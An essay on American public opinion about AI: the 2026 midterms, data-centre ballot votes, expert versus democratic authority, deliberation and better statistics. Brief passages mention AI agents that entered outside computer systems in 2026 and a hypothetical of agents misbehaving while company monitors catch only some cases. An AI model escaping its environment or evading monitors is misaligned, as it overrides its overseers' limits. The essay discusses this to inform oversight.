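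Trust in the government depends partly on who runs it. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By 2026, under a Republican president, Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans. Many Americans also distrust businesses and the political parties on AI. Gallup found that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier, and 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well.

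If 66% of people want more regulation and 67% doubt the government can regulate effectively, at least 33% must hold both views. The two views are compatible, since someone can think food inspectors do poor work and still want more inspections. When Navigator asked who should regulate AI, respondents put the most trust in independent experts outside government and industry.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

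Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026, and *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump’s economic policies* (Associated Press, 2026) attributes the Republican losses to rising prices. In a New York Times/Siena poll shortly before the election, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, compared with 22% for the economy (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026). After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI had driven the votes of 1% of voters (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

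Campaigns gave AI far more attention than those figures would justify. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, ahead of crime. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran ads against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). Hashim and colleagues argue that AI feeds into worries about jobs, corruption and electricity bills. A voter who blames a new data centre for a higher bill would probably tell a pollster that the issue was prices, so 1% may be too low. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI. That is possible, but the Democrats won almost everywhere, so any issue they advertised on would appear to have helped them.

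*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that when AI was on the ballot in local contests, the side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of 41. The measures voters approved included five full bans and twelve partial ones. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. The results do not reflect the balance of national opinion, because such contests tend to arise where a project has already stirred up opposition. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* puts national opposition to new data centres at 44%.

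The AI industry's own money had little visible effect. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, put $79 million of AI money into races for 68 congressional seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light national rules, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to an opponent who also campaigned on AI safety. In November, most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost, which reflects that year's politics more than AI. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million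 election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts nine defeats in the first twelve competitive races called, but it combines the cryptocurrency industry's money with AI's.

The winners will still write AI policy. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 with mandatory testing and official approval of the most powerful models, although the president would have to sign it. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to divide over the details. Because AI hardly influenced how people voted, legislators have to decide how much weight to give to what the public says about it.

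### Should experts decide instead?

Some would argue that experts should decide AI policy because the public is misinformed about AI, policy should be based on the facts, and experts know the facts better. The philosopher Jason Brennan makes a general case of this kind in *Against Democracy* (2016), where he argues that citizens have a right not to live under incompetent decisions.

The public overestimates some of AI's risks and underestimates others. Most Americans think an average driver is safer than a driverless car, which is wrong for Waymo's cars on city streets. But people have also underestimated how fast AI improves and overlooked risks from how companies collect data. A legislator who wanted to correct for these errors would not know whether to make the rules looser or stricter. The public also doesn't fear every new technology. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science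 and society, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that in a 1999 poll about the internet, 62% liked having access to so much information, and that Pew saw no worry comparable to today's about AI.

Policy should track the facts, but facts alone don't determine which policy is best. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI doing tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Many were open to AI if a person reviewed its work. Some of them may underestimate how well the software performs. Others may want somebody they can question or sue when a diagnosis is wrong, which better information about error rates wouldn't provide.

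A mistaken belief also matters to policy only if correcting it would change the choice. Suppose a safety test costs $1 billion in delays and would prevent a disaster costing $500 billion. The test is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. Someone who believes the chance is 9% and then learns that it is 1% should still want the test. But a ban that would prevent the same disaster at a cost of $25 billion is worthwhile only if the chance is above 5%, so the same correction should change his mind about the ban. His error therefore gives legislators a reason to discount his support for the ban but not for the test. Pollsters would learn more by asking about both policies than by asking whether people want "more regulation".

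Buchanan's focus groups on data centres show something similar. When he explained that data centres help to run satellite navigation and Netflix, some participants replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more data centres were needed. They accepted the fact but kept their view, and their reply is fair. Persily warned against treating objections about electricity, water and the environment as irrational.

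Experts know better than the public on some questions but not others. Engineers who test AI models know far more than most voters about how those models fail. But AI researchers' forecast of when AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics was decades too late, and employers expected job cuts from AI too soon. Specialists and superforecasters also disagree widely about extinction risk, so leaving decisions to experts would require someone to choose which experts to trust.

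Even if the experts were right about everything, it wouldn't follow that they should be in charge. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls this mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy. A dietitian may know what a man should eat without having any right to control his diet. Authority over people who disagree has to be justified on grounds they could reasonably accept, and they may reasonably suspect that the experts have undetected biases.

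### The better cases for each side

A stronger argument for expert bodies starts from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If 10,001 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each is independently right 51% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each person is right only 49% of the time. A large vote is reliable when voters' errors are independent and the average voter does slightly better than chance. Systematic error breaks those conditions, so when most people lean the wrong way on a technical question, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

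Independent central banks are a precedent for an independent AI agency. Many democracies let them set interest rates, partly because politicians are tempted to cut rates before an election. The economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. This was a correlation across a small number of countries, and countries where the public dislikes inflation may be more likely to make their central banks independent. An AI agency with similar independence could test a model in weeks, without waiting for Congress, and could refuse a licence that a major political donor wanted.

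The comparison fails because AI policy has no agreed goal. A central bank has a target, such as 2% inflation, that elected politicians chose or approved and that anyone can check. Nobody has agreed, for example, how many job losses to accept in exchange for how much faster medical research. Experts would be deciding that themselves while appearing only to measure AI's effects. Condorcet's theorem is also an argument against relying on experts when they share an error, as they did when they underestimated AI's recent progress.

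The case for public control is that the public bears AI's risks, often without a choice. People could decide whether to go online in 1999, Yam says, but now they often can't tell when they are dealing with AI. Workers have no vote at work on whether their employer adopts it. AI experts, who often have money at stake, also want different things from the public. In Pew's surveys, 51% of experts but only 13% of the public would trust AI to make important decisions. Voters can remove a legislator who misjudges the balance between AI's benefits and risks, but they can't remove a panel of scientists.

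*What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) argues that rules that ignore public opinion risk losing both legitimacy and effectiveness. Defenders of expertise can answer that rules that fail to prevent a disaster would lose legitimacy faster.

In the most defensible arrangement, elected legislators decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, and a specialist body determines whether a given system stays within the limit. Public misperceptions then weaken the public's claim to estimate the size of a risk, but not its claim to decide which risks are worth taking. The two roles can't be fully separated, because someone has to define a harm before anyone can measure it, and a word like "catastrophe" can cover anything from a costly cyberattack to a million deaths. Legislators should choose such definitions in public.

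### How errors could misdirect oversight

Governments respond quickly to harms that occur on a particular date and have identifiable victims. On 21 January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received the robocall that imitated Joe Biden. By 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission had declared that a law against robocalls with artificial voices also covered AI-generated ones. The ruling was sensible and easy to make, and the commission had begun to look into the subject before the call. But the call had little effect, whereas young workers in occupations exposed to AI have lost ground for more than three years. That decline has been gradual, so no single day of it would prompt a hearing.

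Overreacting to a vivid harm can itself do serious harm. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany shut eight reactors within months. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the greatest harm to society was deaths from air pollution. Those deaths were scattered and anonymous. Germans may still have preferred them to a small risk of a meltdown, but few politicians presented the choice that way.

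Rules written after an incident can prevent other harms if they address the general failure behind it. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. This rule has prevented many other kinds of poisoning because it covered untested drugs in general, not just that solvent. Legislators face the same choice after the 2026 cases in which AI agents entered outside computer systems. A requirement to show that an agent can't leave its test environment would address future incidents that a ban on one kind of test set-up could miss.

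Slow legislation is a bigger problem when the technology it covers grows exponentially. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with no specific rules for general-purpose models. The rules that legislators later added for these models began to apply in August 2025, 52 months after the proposal. If AI capabilities double every seven months, they doubled about seven times over those 52 months, a more than hundredfold increase. A legislator who assumed linear growth, with capabilities rising by their initial level every seven months, would have expected roughly an eightfold increase (1 + 52/7) and might have thought a four-year process was tolerable.

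Politicians can also misread public opinion on AI, as American state legislators did on conservative policies. Before the midterms, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both grew more sceptical of data centres. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, took this as a response to public resistance, but said in a *Newsweek* discussion reported by Mills that he had not seen the governors' private polls. Politicians would overestimate opposition if they treated the 40 local victories as representative of national opinion, and would conclude that voters don't care if they looked only at the 1%.

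Experts may also misjudge how often the public interacts with AI. Nearly 80% of the AI experts Pew surveyed thought that people in the United States interact with AI almost constantly or several times a day, but only 27% of the public said they did. The experts may be generalising from their own habits, or the public may not notice the AI in a spam filter or a map, in which case the experts are right. Pew's question doesn't distinguish between these explanations or show whether experts misjudge what the public wants.

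Citizens' guesses about one another's views matter too, because people are less likely to speak up for a view they think is unpopular. The best evidence comes from climate policy. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues found in 2022 that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but that Americans estimated this support at 37% to 43%. If respondents had only been hedging towards 50%, their estimates would not have fallen below it. If people make the same mistake about AI rules, most could support a rule while believing that most others don't. Pollsters could check this cheaply by asking respondents for their own view and for the share of others they think agree with it.

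### Better-informed publics

One remedy for misreading public opinion is to measure it better and publish it more often. Dreksler and colleagues want governments to fund regular surveys with fixed wording, because small changes in terms or time horizon can produce very different answers. Many Americans would welcome the results. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that over two thirds want policy news to include reliable data on public opinion always or most of the time, though the organisation has an interest in that finding because it exists to give the public more influence. More polls would also make uninformed opinion easier to see without making it better informed.

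Deliberation is meant to inform public opinion. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefings, let them question experts and argue in small groups, and then survey them again. They also survey a control group that skips the discussion, to measure how much opinion would have changed anyway. A team at Stanford University ran a deliberative poll on AI chatbots for Meta in 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. By the end, most accepted chatbots that behave like people, provided users know they are talking to AI. Meta, which makes such chatbots, paid for the exercise, and a sponsor who picks the questions can influence the result.

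Smaller panels can explore people's views in more detail. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) describe two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors had to choose between more accurate AI systems and systems that could explain their decisions. They generally preferred accuracy in medical cases, but valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice. These views are more discriminating than "concerned" or "excited", and they don't fit the idea that the public fears whatever it can't understand.

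Belgium's government convened 60 randomly selected citizens over three weekends in 2024 to discuss AI in Europe. With 60 people, chance alone can move a percentage by about 13 points either way, and people willing to spend three weekends on politics are unusual. More importantly, once participants have learned a great deal about the subject, they no longer resemble the public. A government can say what citizens would want if they had time to study the question, but it still has to persuade millions who haven't studied it. Deliberation therefore seems more useful for setting goals and trade-offs before legislators draft a bill than as a substitute for their vote.

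### Better measurements, and who holds the data

Official statistics would help with beliefs about jobs, if employers gave honest answers. Mamo suggested rules on AI-related layoffs but admitted that it is hard to tell when automation was responsible. In 2025, New York State added a box to its layoff form for employers to tick if automation was a reason. According to early press reports, no company had ticked it. Firms may have had nothing to report, or may not have wanted the publicity. Better statistics would count hires as well as dismissals, by age and occupation, because the decline among young workers came from reduced hiring. Governments could compile much of this from payroll tax records without asking employers for their reasons.

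Mandatory incident reports can't show how common incidents are unless they come with figures on use. US regulators have required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, but not how far the vehicles drive, so the reports alone can't give a crash rate. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, likewise requires them to report critical safety incidents but not how many tasks their systems carried out.

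Judging companies by their incident counts can also penalize those that monitor more carefully. Suppose one company's agents misbehave 40 times in a million tasks and its monitors catch 30 of these. A rival's agents misbehave 100 times in a million tasks and its monitors catch five. The public will see 30 incidents at the first company and five at the rival, and will trust the rival more even though its agents misbehave more often. Aviation authorities eased a similar problem by letting American pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties. AI regulators could also test companies' monitors by planting known failures and checking how many each company finds.

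If a rule takes effect at a measured threshold, regulators don't have to wait for a scandal before acting. The EU's law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is easy to check but goes out of date. If better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability threefold each year, then after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with a ninth of the calculations, and the presumption would not apply to the new model. The European Commission can revise the threshold, but it has to notice these improvements in time.

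Thresholds for jobs rely on noisier data. A law might fund retraining when young workers in occupations exposed to AI fall five percentage points behind their peers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in the payroll records would have triggered this law, but the much smaller gap in the government's survey would not. A law tied to layoffs would have missed the decline altogether. Legislators would have to choose a data source before they knew whom it would favour.

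Most of this depends on data that private companies hold. Waymo supplied the mileage behind its own safety record, a payroll company owns the best evidence on young workers, and AI companies decide which of their agents' failures the public hears about. Persily and Nick Penniman, who runs the reform group Issue One, want outsiders to test AI systems before release, but it matters a good deal who pays the testers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories they inspected then cut their pollution.
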